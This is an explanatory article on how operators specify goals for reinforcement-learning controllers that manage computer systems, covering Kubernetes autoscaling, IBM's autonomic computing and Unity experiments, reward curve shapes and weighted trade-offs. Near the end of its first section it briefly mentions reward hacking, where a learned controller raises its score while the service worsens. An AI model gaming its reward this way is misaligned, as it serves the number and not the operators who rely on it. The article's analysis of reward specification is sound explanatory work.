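# Reward functions as operator goals: how people tell a reinforcement-learning controller what a computer system is for

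## What does it mean to manage a computer system by a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest total of a numerical score, the reward. Researchers have used it to run computer systems since at least the mid-2000s, for example to decide how many servers a website should have at a given moment. Someone has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the score. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, this rule is the only way the operator (the person or organisation responsible for the system) can tell the controller (the program that manages it) what the system is for.

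### A web service and its replicas

An online shop might run its web service as several identical copies, or replicas, and spread incoming requests across them. If it runs too few, requests queue up, pages load slowly and some requests fail, but if it runs too many, the shop pays for idle machines. Traffic changes from minute to minute, so a person or program has to keep choosing the number. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, describe the traditional answer as massive overprovisioning, which means buying enough capacity for the worst spike and leaving it running.

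More sophisticated management needs measurements. Operators track metrics such as processor (CPU) use, memory use, the rate of incoming requests, the share of requests that fail, and response time. An average response time can hide very slow requests, so operators also look at the tail, meaning the slowest responses. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the time within which 95% of requests finish.

A service-level objective (SLO) sets a target for a metric over a period. The shop might require its service to answer 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds over 30 days. If ten million requests arrive, 100,000 may be slower and the shop still meets its objective. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with a customer that includes such targets. The provider earns a fee for the promised service and pays a penalty when it falls short. The shop's own engineers can work to an SLO without a contract,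 but the company that rents them the machines would normally sign an SLA.

### The threshold rule

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on a cluster of machines, comes with a controller for this job, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA). A pod is the unit that Kubernetes starts and stops, and here it amounts to one replica. The operator picks a metric and a target value. Every 15 seconds, by default, the autoscaler compares the two. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the calculation:

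$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric value}}{\text{desired metric value}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the target is 70% CPU use and four replicas are running at 90%. Then 4 × 90/70 = 5.14, so the autoscaler increases the number of replicas to six. If the four were running at 75%, the ratio of current to target use would be 1.07, within the default 10% tolerance, and the autoscaler would keep four replicas.

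If traffic then falls until six replicas sit at 35%, the formula gives three, but the autoscaler doesn't drop to three immediately. It uses the highest count it computed in the previous five minutes, so a short lull doesn't shut down replicas that the service will soon need again. When the operator specifies several metrics, the autoscaler computes a count for each and uses the largest.

These defaults imply that slow pages are worse than idle machines, a preference the operator never writes down. The five-minute wait applies only to removing replicas, and the controller uses the largest count. Both choices err towards paying for too much capacity.

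The rule has two weaknesses that matter here. One is that CPU use is a stand-in. *ARBITER* (2026), a paper on automated repair in Kubernetes, points out that the built-in control loop works with pods and machines, while SLOs concern what users experience. Slow requests may come from overloaded replicas, and then more replicas help. They may also come from a database lock or a faulty software release, and then more replicas do nothing, or do harm if they land on machines that are already busy. (A learning controller whose only action is to change the replica count has the same limitation. No reward can make it release a lock.)

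*VERA* (2026), a paper on scaling memory by reinforcement learning, observes that threshold rules also react late, only after a metric has crossed its limit. But each scaling decision changes the conditions for the next one, so scaling is a sequence of linked decisions, and there is standard mathematics for such sequences.

### The same service as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, usually written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark for replica control that makes most of these parts concrete.

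The state $s_t$ is what the controller can observe at step $t$. In the benchmark it consists of six numbers: CPU use, memory use, request rate, p95 response time, error rate and the current number of replicas, which runs from 1 to 10. The action $a_t$ is a change in the number of replicas, chosen from −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. The transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describe how likely each next state is, given the present state and action. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real service, where they are determined by how the traffic and the software behave.

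"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a web service this is an approximation, because six current readings do not show that traffic has been climbing for ten minutes or that a sale starts at noon.

The reward is one number per step. Before rescaling it for training, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$r_t = -\left(0.01 \times \text{replicas}_t + 1.0 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{SLO violated}]\right)$$

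where the last symbol equals 1 if response time is over its limit or the error rate is over 5%, and 0 otherwise. The 0.01 is a price in dollars per replica per step. The reward is always negative, so the best a controller can do is lose little. The formula also fixes an exchange rate: one step in violation costs as much as 100 replica-steps, which at 15 seconds a step is one spare replica for 25 minutes.

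A controller that grabbed the best reward at each step would be short-sighted. Reinforcement learning maximises the return instead, the sum of the rewards that follow an action:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 15-second steps, a reward 17 minutes away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the controller's rule for choosing an action, written as the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

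In one pass of the loop, with invented readings, the service has four replicas at 90% CPU and is handling 200 requests a minute, of which 1% fail. Its p95 is 240 ms against a limit of 200. The reward for this state is −(0.04 + 1) = −1.04. The controller feeds the six readings into its policy, a small neural network in this benchmark, which outputs +2, so two more replicas start. Fifteen seconds later, if they have come up in time, the same load is spread over six replicas, CPU use is near 60% and p95 is down to 150 ms. The new reward is −0.06. If the controller had kept four replicas, the reward would have been roughly −1.04 again. During training, the learning algorithm uses such differences to make +2 more likely in states like this one, and it has no other information about whether adding replicas was a good idea.

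The threshold rule would also have gone to six, but the two approaches differ before a spike. Suppose the request rate usually keeps climbing once it passes a certain level, and a new replica takes a minute to start. CPU use is still at 60%, so the threshold rule does nothing. A controller that adds two replicas now lowers its reward by 0.02 on each of the next four steps, or 0.08 in total. If that prevents a single step in violation, it avoids a penalty of 1, so the return is higher even though those four rewards are lower.

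In the benchmark, the threshold rule did better than this argument would suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained six learning algorithms for 50,000 steps each (about nine days of service time) and compared them with the HPA formula at a 70% target on six traffic patterns. The threshold rule was the cheapest controller on all six patterns, excluding one algorithm that settled on a single replica whatever the traffic. On bursty traffic, the learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common choice for autoscaling) had 54% fewer SLO violations than the rule, at 24% higher cost. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a violation matters compared with a dollar of server time. The operator has to supply that figure, because no measurement of the system can.

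### What IBM asked for in 2001

The wish to give a computer system a purpose and leave the details to the system is older than reinforcement-learning controllers. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a speech at Harvard, and IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, followed in October. It named complexity as the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, and by some estimates the world would need 200 million IT workers to support a billion people online. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. A business owner would similarly set the policy and leave the system to work out the implementation. One sample instruction, which would still be demanding for a computer system today, was to watch the company's competitors and,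 if they were winning in some market, adjust prices and the supply chain to match.

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, gave the definition that later IBM work repeated: "computing systems that can manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators". Their design attaches a manager program to each server, database or other component. The manager monitors the component, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using stored knowledge throughout. This is the loop described above, with planning in place of a learned policy.

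In 2004 Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh, both at IBM, distinguished three forms of high-level guidance: action policies, goal policies and utility functions. In this older literature, a "policy" is an instruction that people write for the system, whereas in reinforcement learning it is the controller's own rule for choosing actions.

Here is one wish, "keep the pages fast and don't pay for more servers than that takes", in each of the three forms.

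| Kind of guidance | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Action policy: what to do | If p95 is above 200 ms and fewer than 10 replicas are running, add one. If p95 is below 100 ms and more than one is running, remove one. |
| Goal policy: which states are acceptable | p95 at most 200 ms, with at most 6 replicas. |
| Utility function: how good each state is | $U = \mathbb{1}[\text{p95} \le 200\text{ ms}] - 0.01 \times \text{replicas}$ |

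The action policy is the easiest to write and check, but its author has to know how the system works inside. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues object in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that this defeats the purpose of freeing administrators from such details. Rules can also conflict. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, give the example of a web tier and an application tier whose rules both call for more servers when there aren't enough for both. Sometimes nobody finds the conflict until the system is running. The HPA is closest to this group because, although the operator supplies a target, a fixed formula determines what happens next.

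A goal policy leaves the method open, but it only divides states into those that meet the goal and those that don't. Suppose a busy evening calls for eight replicas to keep p95 under 200 ms. No state then satisfies both parts of the goal, and the policy doesn't specify which part to give up. On a quiet morning, four replicas and six replicas both meet the goal, so the policy doesn't require a system running six to drop to four, even though that would save money.

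The utility function gives a clear choice in both cases. On the busy evening, eight replicas with fast pages score 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and six with slow pages score −0.06. On the quiet morning, four replicas score 0.96 and six score 0.94. The difficulty is now in writing the function, because, as Huebscher and McCann note, every aspect that influences the decision needs a number. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, supports utility functions but concedes that people find them "difficult and awkward to specify". Even the small function in the table has a flaw. Like a goal policy, it checks only whether response time meets a target, so a p95 of 210 ms scores the same as a p95 of five seconds.

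Where an SLA exists, it already provides some of the numbers. Walsh and colleagues suggest that a utility function can reflect the contract's payments and penalties and also allow for the data centre's reputation. They tried such functions in a prototype data centre at IBM.

Apart from the error-rate condition, the benchmark's reward is the utility function in the table minus 1. The two kinds of function are similar, but systems use them differently. A utility function ranks states. To act on it, the IBM managers needed a performance model, which predicts the response time for a given number of servers, and an optimiser to search for the best reachable state. A controller that receives a reward at every step can learn by trial and error which actions lead to a high total, without being given a performance model. Tesauro and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same prototype in 2005.

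### One number for many wishes

The controller works only from the reward, which is a single number, so the operator's several goals must be combined into that number. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes an autoscaler whose reward adds up four terms: meeting the SLO, using CPU efficiently, completing requests successfully and keeping the system stable. Its designers gave the SLO term a weight of 0.55 after repeated tuning with their priorities in mind. A fast but wasteful hour and a thrifty but slightly slow one can produce the same total, and the learning algorithm then treats them as equally good.

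Some wishes never get written down. Kephart gives the example of an instruction to update the operating system's patches every four months, which looks trivial to program. IBM researchers who watched administrators at work found that such instructions have many exceptions. An administrator knows to wait if the patch might break other software or the system is too busy that day to take offline. A later talk, *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011), works through a utility function for data-centre cooling that includes a factor of 1 for each temperature sensor below the limit and a factor of 0 for each one above it. Because the factors are multiplied, the score is zero whether one sensor out of ten overheats or all ten do. Most administrators would much rather have one, but the function doesn't express that preference.

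The shop's wishes also change when it signs a stricter contract, its budget shrinks, or the holiday season makes an outage cost ten times what it did in the spring. An administrator can understand the change from a single email, but a controller trained on the old reward usually still acts on the old priorities until someone edits the reward and retrains it.

Kephart and Chess warned in 2003, before learned controllers were common, that a self-managing system reduces everyday human error but greatly magnifies the consequences of any mistake people make in specifying its goals. Such mistakes are also hard to trace, because a goal affects the system's behaviour only indirectly. A learned controller adds the risk of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the service gets worse for the operator. Kephart and Chess concluded that engineers need to make sure both that people specify goals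 correctly and that systems behave reasonably even when people haven't done so.

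## How is a single goal turned into a number?

If an operator's only goal is for a service to answer within 30 milliseconds, somebody still has to choose the reward the controller receives at 29 ms, 31 ms and 200 ms, because the target alone doesn't determine these values. Researchers mostly set them with one of a few standard curves. The choice of curve matters most when the service is already missing its target.

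### Five shapes for a 30 ms target

In the table, $x$ is the response time in milliseconds and 0 is the best score, so each entry is the controller's penalty for one step. The last column gives the number of steps at 31 ms whose total penalty equals that of one step at 200 ms.

| Shape | Formula | 29 ms | 31 ms | 200 ms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $-1$ if $x > 30$, else 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
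| Straight line | $1 - x/30$ if $x > 30$, else 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −5.67 | 170 |
| Sigmoid | $\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-30)/5}} - 1$ | −0.45 | −0.55 | −1.00 | 1.8 |
| Quadratic penalty | $1 - (x/30)^2$ if $x > 30$, else 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −43.4 | 640 |
| Clipped penalty | $-\min(x/30,\ 2.5)$ if $x > 30$, else 0 | 0 | −1.03 | −2.50 | 2.4 |

With a step reward, only the number of misses counts, not their size. Zhang and colleagues use one in their replica benchmark, and so does *Reclaimer* (2023), a controller that divides processor cores among the small services making up an application. Its reward is −1 for any second in which the 99th-percentile response time exceeds the target. If that time falls from 200 ms to 31 ms but is still above the target, the reward for that second doesn't change. The improvement may still increase the return, which the controller maximises, because a service at 31 ms will probably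 get back under the target sooner.

The height of a step is easy to get wrong. Some designers give a bonus for each success as well as a penalty for each miss, and *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) proves that the two add up. If the bonus is $\beta$ and the penalty is $w$, the controller behaves as though the penalty were $w + \beta$. Suppose an operator sets a penalty of 1 for missing an ordinary deadline and 3 for missing an urgent one, and adds a bonus of 1 for every deadline met. The effective penalties are 2 and 4, so urgent tasks count twice as much as ordinary ones instead of three times as much, as the operator intended. In the paper's tests, this kind of shift left even the exact best policy for the written reward up to 10.4% off the optimum for the intended goal.

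The straight line makes every extra millisecond past the target equally bad. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007) used it in *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, with a target of 1,000 ms, for a controller that caps a server's power draw. They chose the shape to reflect the common assumption in customer contracts that there is no incentive to beat the target and a constant incentive to improve once the service violates it. A small overshoot adds almost no penalty, so running slightly late is worthwhile if it saves a little power. Their learned policies did save more power than a hand-written one, with somewhat higher mean response times.

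A reward can also keep rising at the same rate after the target is met. *NL-CPS* (2026), a system for placing a Kubernetes cluster's control software, deducts 0.5 points per millisecond of latency on the grounds that lower is always better. Cutting latency from 30 ms to 29 ms therefore raises the reward as much as cutting it from 200 ms to 199 ms, and the controller will sacrifice other goals for speed that no user notices. The same reward deducts points for processor use only above 85%, since a machine at 60% isn't overloaded.

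A sigmoid is a smoothed step. The one in the table is a rescaled version of a curve from IBM, which *Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Das, Tesauro and Walsh, 2005) gives as $200/(1+e^{(x-40)/5}) - 100$. The IBM curve runs from +100 for very fast responses to −100 for very slow ones, with its midpoint at 40 ms. Crossing the midpoint by a millisecond changes the value little, which suits noisy measurements. A service exactly on target gets only half the available value, which rewards the controller for keeping a margin. But the curve flattens quickly. In the table's version, a service at 45 ms has lost 95% of what it can lose, and beyond that the sigmoid penalizes further delay barely more than the step does.

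The quadratic penalty emphasises how severe a violation is. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIR*, use it in an autoscaler for chains of machine-learning services. They argue that threshold rewards produce controllers that add capacity only after a violation and then swing between too much and too little. That is a reasonable worry for their own system, because it scores each 30-second decision by itself. A controller that maximises a longer return can learn to act before a spike even with a threshold reward, as the replica example showed. A quadratic penalty can also let a single extreme reading outweigh hours of ordinary ones. Su and colleagues clip each part of their reward to a fixed range, so their penalty stops growing at the limit of that range.

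In *RAPID*, Penney, Li and colleagues (2023) explain why they clip the penalty for slow responses. Their controller protects an important service by throttling less important jobs on the same machine. If response time is at least 2.5 times the target, the right action is always to throttle as hard as possible, so a larger penalty would add noise without changing the decision. They had found one-second readings of 99th-percentile response time that differed from the long-run average by more than 100%. The limit reflects what the controller can do about a violation, and users may well care about the difference between 75 ms and 200 ms. The paper's evaluation measure, the average percentage by which response time exceeds the target, has no such limit. With a 30 ms target, a step at 200 ms counts as 567% and a step at 31 ms counts as 3%.

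Many recent reward functions combine several shapes. *Learning to Remember* gives a reward of 1.0 up to 20 ms, which falls linearly to 0.5 at 50 ms and then drops to a penalty with a floor of −1. The penalty is half the excess over 50 ms divided by 0.1, but the paper doesn't give the unit of the 0.1. If the unit is seconds, the penalty reaches its floor at 250 ms, so 100 ms scores clearly better than 200 ms. If it is milliseconds, the penalty reaches its floor at 50.2 ms, so 100 ms and 200 ms both score −1 and the controller has no reason to prefer the faster one.

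*A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy for Distributed Stream Processing Applications* (2026) starts its quadratic penalty at a "safe" latency below the target, so that the controller can correct course before latency reaches the limit. A curve that is flat below the target doesn't penalize wasted resources, so another part of the reward has to. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026), which tunes processor frequencies to save power, fits its whole curve to past measurements. The reward peaks at the lowest-power setting that still meets the target, falling sharply if the system is slower than that and gently if it uses more power than it needs.

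### From response time to servers in IBM's Unity

A curve over response times has to be converted into a number of servers for each application. Unity, the prototype data centre in which Walsh and colleagues tried out utility functions in 2004, does this in two stages. Each application has a manager program, and one arbiter divides the servers among the applications.

The operator writes a service-level utility $U(S, D)$, the value of delivering service level $S$ (here, average response time) when demand is $D$. The manager also has a performance model $S(C, R, D)$, which predicts the service level for $R$ servers under control settings $C$, such as the way a router shares out requests. From these it computes what each possible number of servers would be worth:

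$$\hat{U}(R) = \max_C \, U\big(S(C, R, D'),\, D'\big)$$

where $D'$ is the demand it forecasts. The arbiter receives one such list of values from every application and picks the division with the highest sum:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} \sum_i \hat{U}_i(R_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i R_i = \bar{R}$$

with $\bar{R}$ the total number of servers. The arbiter needs no knowledge of response times or of what the applications do. It does need all the values on one scale, and money is the obvious candidate. (Whether adding up the applications' values is fair to each of them is a separate matter.)

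In the main experiment, two applications shared three servers for 575 seconds. One was a simulated trading site, whose utility fell from nearly 1,000 units when responses were fast to zero when they were slow, following a fairly sharp sigmoid with its midpoint near 30 ms. The other was a long-running batch job, whose utility rose with the number of servers, up to about 300. To build the performance model, the researchers had measured the trading site's response time with one, two and three servers at several levels of demand, for 15 minutes each, and interpolated between the measurements.

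The next table illustrates the arbiter's choice with invented response times. The trading site earns 1,000/(1 + e^((x−30)/5)) units and the batch job earns 100 per server.

| Servers for trading / batch | Busy period | Total value | Overload | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 18 ms | 917 + 0 = 917 | 60 ms | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 / 1 | 22 ms | 832 + 100 = **932** | 120 ms | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 1 / 2 | 50 ms | 18 + 200 = 218 | 400 ms | 0 + 200 = 200 |
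| 0 / 3 | no service | 0 + 300 = 300 | no service | 0 + 300 = **300** |

In the busy period, the second trading server is worth far more than it would earn on the batch job, and the third is worth slightly less. Similarly, the real arbiter began with one server for trading and two for the batch job, then moved a second server to trading when demand rose.

### The overload episode

Then demand rose further, until even three servers couldn't bring the trading site's response time low enough to earn anything. The arbiter gave all three to the batch job, leaving the more valuable application with no servers at the busiest moment of the run. When demand had fallen from its peak, the value of three servers to the trading site jumped back to nearly 1,000, and the arbiter returned them all.

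Walsh and colleagues report this as correct behaviour, and it is correct under their utility function. Servers that can't earn anything on one application are better used on another where they can. If a contract really pays nothing for slow trades, and nobody minds an outage more than a delay, an operator who overrules the arbiter loses money.

Few operators of a trading site would accept those two conditions. An outage stops customers from selling, whereas they would hardly notice a 60 ms wait for a page. The outage also comes when the most customers are trying to log in. The general form $U(S, D)$ can take demand into account, but the trading site's utility depended only on response time, not separately on demand or the data centre's reputation. An administrator might have preferred to turn some requests away and serve the rest quickly, but the system couldn't do that because the experiment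 held the control settings fixed.

The cause is the flat part of the curve. At 60 ms the sigmoid is almost at its floor, which is also the score for no service at all. Lowering the floor wouldn't help. IBM's 2005 version had a floor of −100, but if a site scores −100 both with every server and with none, the arbiter still gives the servers to other sites. The later experiments required the arbiter to give each trading site at least one server, which in an overload may be little better than none.

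A curve that keeps falling past the target prevents the episode. If each point of loss in the first table is worth 1,000 units, the straight-line penalty gives a score of −1,000 with three overloaded trading servers and −3,000 with two. As long as a complete lack of service scores worse than slow service, all three servers stay on the trading site. The quadratic penalty gives the same allocation by a wider margin. The clipped penalty also works here, because 60 ms is under its limit of 75 ms, but it would fail if three servers could only get down to 90 ms. With an unlimited penalty, however, one hopelessly overloaded application can take every server from all the others for as long as the overload lasts, even though the extra servers help it little.

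Another remedy is to reward the controller for improvement during a violation, before the service is back at its target. *A Dynamic Vertical Scaling Strategy* has a recovery term that rewards reductions in 95th-percentile latency while the service is over its limit, and it stops rewarding low processor use until the service is compliant again.

The same incentive to give up exists with only one application if capacity costs money. Suppose that in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark even the maximum of ten replicas can't meet the SLO. Ten replicas score −1.10 per step and one scores −1.01, so the controller scores better by running one while the overload lasts. *Reclaimer*'s reward has no cost term during a violation, so the controller scores the same whether or not it tries to meet the SLO.

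*Cloud Resource Allocation for Cloud-Based Automotive Applications* (2017) describes a learned controller that gave up in this way. It bids for cloud capacity to finish a car's computing tasks by a deadline, and pays a fixed penalty for each miss. The cheapest sufficient bid for one task was $2.06. When the penalty was raised from $2 to $3.50, the policy switched from bidding nothing to bidding just enough. When the penalty was held at $3.50 and the task was made larger, the policy went back to bidding nothing once finishing cost more than missing. Raising a fixed penalty only raises the cost at which the controller stops bidding. In Unity's overload, no number of available servers could meet the target, so if the penalty had been a pure step, raising it wouldn't have changed the decision.

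### Utility as the reward

In the 2005 comparison, Unity's managers learned the value of servers without a performance model, using the utility itself as the reward. *Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning* (Tesauro, 2005) describes this reward as the payment or penalty under the customer's SLA, on a common scale such as dollars. A higher return therefore means that the controller is earning the data centre more money. The experiments had no real customer contracts, though, so the researchers still had to judge relative importance themselves. They chose the sizes of the two utilities so that trading would be "somewhat more important, but not overwhelmingly so".

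The set-up had five servers, one trading site and one batch job. The trading site's utility was the 40 ms sigmoid given above, and the batch job earned −20, 8, 34, 58, 80 or 100 for zero to five servers. The comparator was a queueing model, a formula that predicts waiting times from arrival and service rates. If each server can handle $\mu$ requests a second and $\lambda$ requests a second arrive for $R$ servers, the predicted response time is

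$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda / R}$$

If $\mu = 120$, close to what IBM later measured for this application, and 200 requests arrive each second, two servers would respond in 50 ms on average and score −76, while three would respond in 19 ms and score 97. The trading site would therefore gain 173 units from the third server, and the batch job would lose 24. Moving a fourth would gain less than 2 units and lose 26, so the best division is three servers for the trading site and two for the batch job.

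The learning manager had no such formula. It kept a table with a row for each of 130 levels of demand and a column for each number of servers from one to five, 650 cells in all. Each cell held an estimate $Q$ of the return from having that many servers at that demand. Every 2.5 seconds the manager updated one cell by a rule called Sarsa(0):

$$\Delta Q(s, R) = \alpha \left[ U + \gamma\, Q(s', R') - Q(s, R) \right]$$

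Here $s$ is the current demand, $U$ is the utility just earned, $s'$ and $R'$ are the next demand and number of servers, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, initially 0.2. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.5. Suppose a cell holds 100, the site earns 80, and the next cell holds 60. The new estimate is 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110, so the cell moves a fifth of the way from 100 to 110, to 102. When the arbiter requests the value of servers, the manager returns the row for current demand.

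With a discount of 0.5, utility earned ten seconds later counts only one-sixteenth as much as utility earned now. This short horizon did no harm in this system, where a server could switch applications with almost no delay.

To help the learner, the researchers first filled the table with a guess that value falls linearly as demand per server rises. They also adjusted neighbouring cells so that more servers never had a lower value than fewer. The arbiter made a random allocation 10% of the time so that the learner would get data on unusual choices.

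Tesauro and colleagues found that, after overnight training, the learner achieved virtually the same average utility as the queueing model, and both did much better than the best fixed allocation. The learner's score included losses from its own mistakes and random trials. When a second trading site was added, the learner scored about 1% higher than the queueing model, a difference that Das and colleagues don't claim is significant. With demand as its only input, the learner matched a model that took considerable research effort to build. But the system was small, and the queueing formula suited it well.

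In the group's next paper, *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006) trained a small neural network on data recorded while a queueing model ran the data centre, so customers were never served by a half-trained controller. The network also received the previous allocation as an input, so it could learn the losses from switching servers. In a test with eight servers, two trading sites and a batch job, it beat the best queueing models by 10.0% and 11.9% in total SLA revenue under two kinds of traffic. When the researchers made each reassigned server unavailable for 4.5 seconds, the gains rose to 16.4% and 27.9%.

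Part of the gain came from the shape of the utility function. The queueing models overestimated how much losing a server would slow responses, so they gave the trading sites slightly too many servers. The network learned utility directly, and near the top of a sigmoid a slightly slower response barely lowers utility. In one comparison, the network raised the batch job's throughput by 12.7% while trading responses slowed by 2.6%.

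The rest came largely from avoiding a version of the 2004 overload. During a heavy spike, one queueing model estimated that a trading site needed seven of the eight servers to earn high utility. Whenever the other site's estimated need rose from one server to two, seven were no longer available, so the arbiter cut the first site to one server and gave five to the batch job. Moments later it switched them back, losing 4.5 seconds of work per server each time. The trained network kept the site at five servers. The utility was still a sigmoid, which encourages all-or-nothing allocations, but such a curve does less damage when the controller has learned how much work is lost by repeatedly switching servers.

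### Changing the goal after training

Near the end of the Unity run, the researchers replaced the trading site's utility curve with one centred on 40 ms. The manager recomputed its values, which now showed high utility with fewer servers. At the next peak in demand, three servers were enough to earn some utility, so the site wasn't abandoned this time. The researchers didn't have to alter the performance model, because it predicts response times and not their utility.

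A learned table is harder to adapt to the change. Under the 40 ms curve, an average response time of 35 ms gets a reward of +46. If the operator tightens the midpoint to 30 ms, the same response time gets −46. The table stores a running estimate of discounted utility, built from thousands of rewards under the old curve, and nobody can recover the response times from that estimate. Tesauro and colleagues concede that the learner might need retraining from scratch after such a change.

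The comparison reverses when customers' behavior changes but the goal stays the same. If customers gradually start making heavier requests, the queueing model becomes less accurate, while a learner that continues to update may adapt. Which approach is easier to maintain therefore depends partly on whether the operator's priorities or the customers' habits change more often.

The hybrid method reduces the problem. When an SLA changes, the operator can run the system with the queueing model, which works with the new utility immediately, while collecting data to retrain the policy. An operator who has stored the raw response times as well as the rewards could also recalculate the old rewards using the new utility and retrain on those. However, the old data will include few examples of states the old policy rarely visited, and a large change of goal is likely to lead the new policy into those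 states.

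## What do the weights between performance, cost and stability mean?

A curve turns one goal into a number. To combine several goals, designers usually take a weighted sum. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the penalties for slow responses, server cost, reconfigurations and so on, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\left(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n\right)$$

The ratios between weights are exchange rates between penalties. The controller's reward rises if it accepts one more unit of penalty $j$ to remove more than $w_j / w_i$ units of penalty $i$. Designers often describe the weights as the importance of each goal, but a weight of 0.9 means little to anyone who doesn't know the units of the penalty it multiplies. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so designers make one independent choice about priorities in a reward with two terms and three in a reward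 with four.

### The price of one more replica

In the replica benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty is 0.01 per step for each replica and 1 for a violated SLO. The controller can't know in advance whether a step will end in a violation, so it weighs the certain penalty for a replica against the chance of a violation. Adding a replica for one step improves the expected reward only if it cuts that chance by more than one percentage point.

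The table works this through for a moment of steady traffic, with invented probabilities.

| Replicas | Chance of a violation | Expected penalty (violation costs 1) | Expected penalty (violation costs 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.080 | **0.048** |
| 5 | 1.5% | **0.065** | 0.053 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.070 | 0.062 |

The fifth replica removes 2.5 percentage points of risk and is worth having. The sixth removes half a point and isn't. If a violation costs only 0.2, a replica has to remove five points to pay for itself, and the best number falls to four. (A replica added now may also prevent a queue that would cause violations later. The controller then compares whole returns, at the same exchange rate.)

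An operator can check the weight when it is put this way. Engineers may have no opinion about whether $\lambda$ should be 1.0, but they can probably say whether they would pay for another machine to cut the risk of a bad 15 seconds from 3% to 2%.

The benchmark also shows how easy it is to get the rate wrong. Zhang and colleagues charge $0.01 per replica at each step, which they describe as an approximation of cloud prices of $0.04 per processor-hour. But an hour contains 240 steps of 15 seconds, so a replica costs $2.40 an hour in the reward, sixty times as much. Unless each replica occupies sixty processors, the one-dollar penalty per violation is equivalent to about 1.7 cents at real server prices. All the learning algorithms trained on the same reward, so the error doesn't favour one over another. But if an operator copied the reward into a real system, believing that a violation costs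 a dollar, the controller would add far too few replicas.

### Units, budgets and other hidden weights

Changing a metric's unit without adjusting its weight changes how much the metric counts relative to the others. If an engineer starts recording excess response time in seconds instead of milliseconds but keeps the same weight, the penalty for slowness becomes a thousand times smaller. Somebody would probably notice that. Normalisation divides each metric by a typical or maximum value so that all the terms run from roughly 0 to 1, and it can have the same effect less visibly.

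*A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (Rossi, 2021) uses a normalised cost with two weights that add up to 1. The performance term applies when response time exceeds 15 ms, and the resource term is proportional to the number of replicas, with a maximum of ten. If the resource term is the share of that maximum in use, then under equal weights each replica adds 0.05 to the cost and a violation adds 0.5. An extra replica therefore has to reduce the probability of a violation by ten percentage points to offset the cost it adds, compared with one point in the benchmark above. Raising the maximum to twenty replicas would lower the requirement to five points, even though both weights would still be 0.5 and the price of a server would not have changed.

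"Equal weights" sounds like a balance between speed and thrift. In Rossi's simulation it produced this:

| Weights (performance / resources) | Q-learning: time in violation, average replicas | Deep Q-learning: time in violation, average replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 3.2%, 4.2 | 1.1%, 6.6 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 13.3%, 5.1 | 39.2%, 3.6 |
| 0 / 1 | 42.3%, 3.9 | 88.5%, 1.6 |

Deep Q-learning, which estimates future cost with a neural network, responds to the weights as expected. However, under equal weights it missed its target 39% of the time, which few operators would consider balanced. Plain Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table, doesn't respond as expected. When the resource weight rose from 0 to 0.5, it used more replicas rather than fewer, and it also missed the target more often. Rossi attributes this to slow learning, since the algorithm was still trying out actions when the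 experiment ended. The weights therefore describe the behaviour that training aims for, and an undertrained controller may behave very differently. An operator who adjusts weights until the behaviour looks right could be compensating for bad training without realising it.

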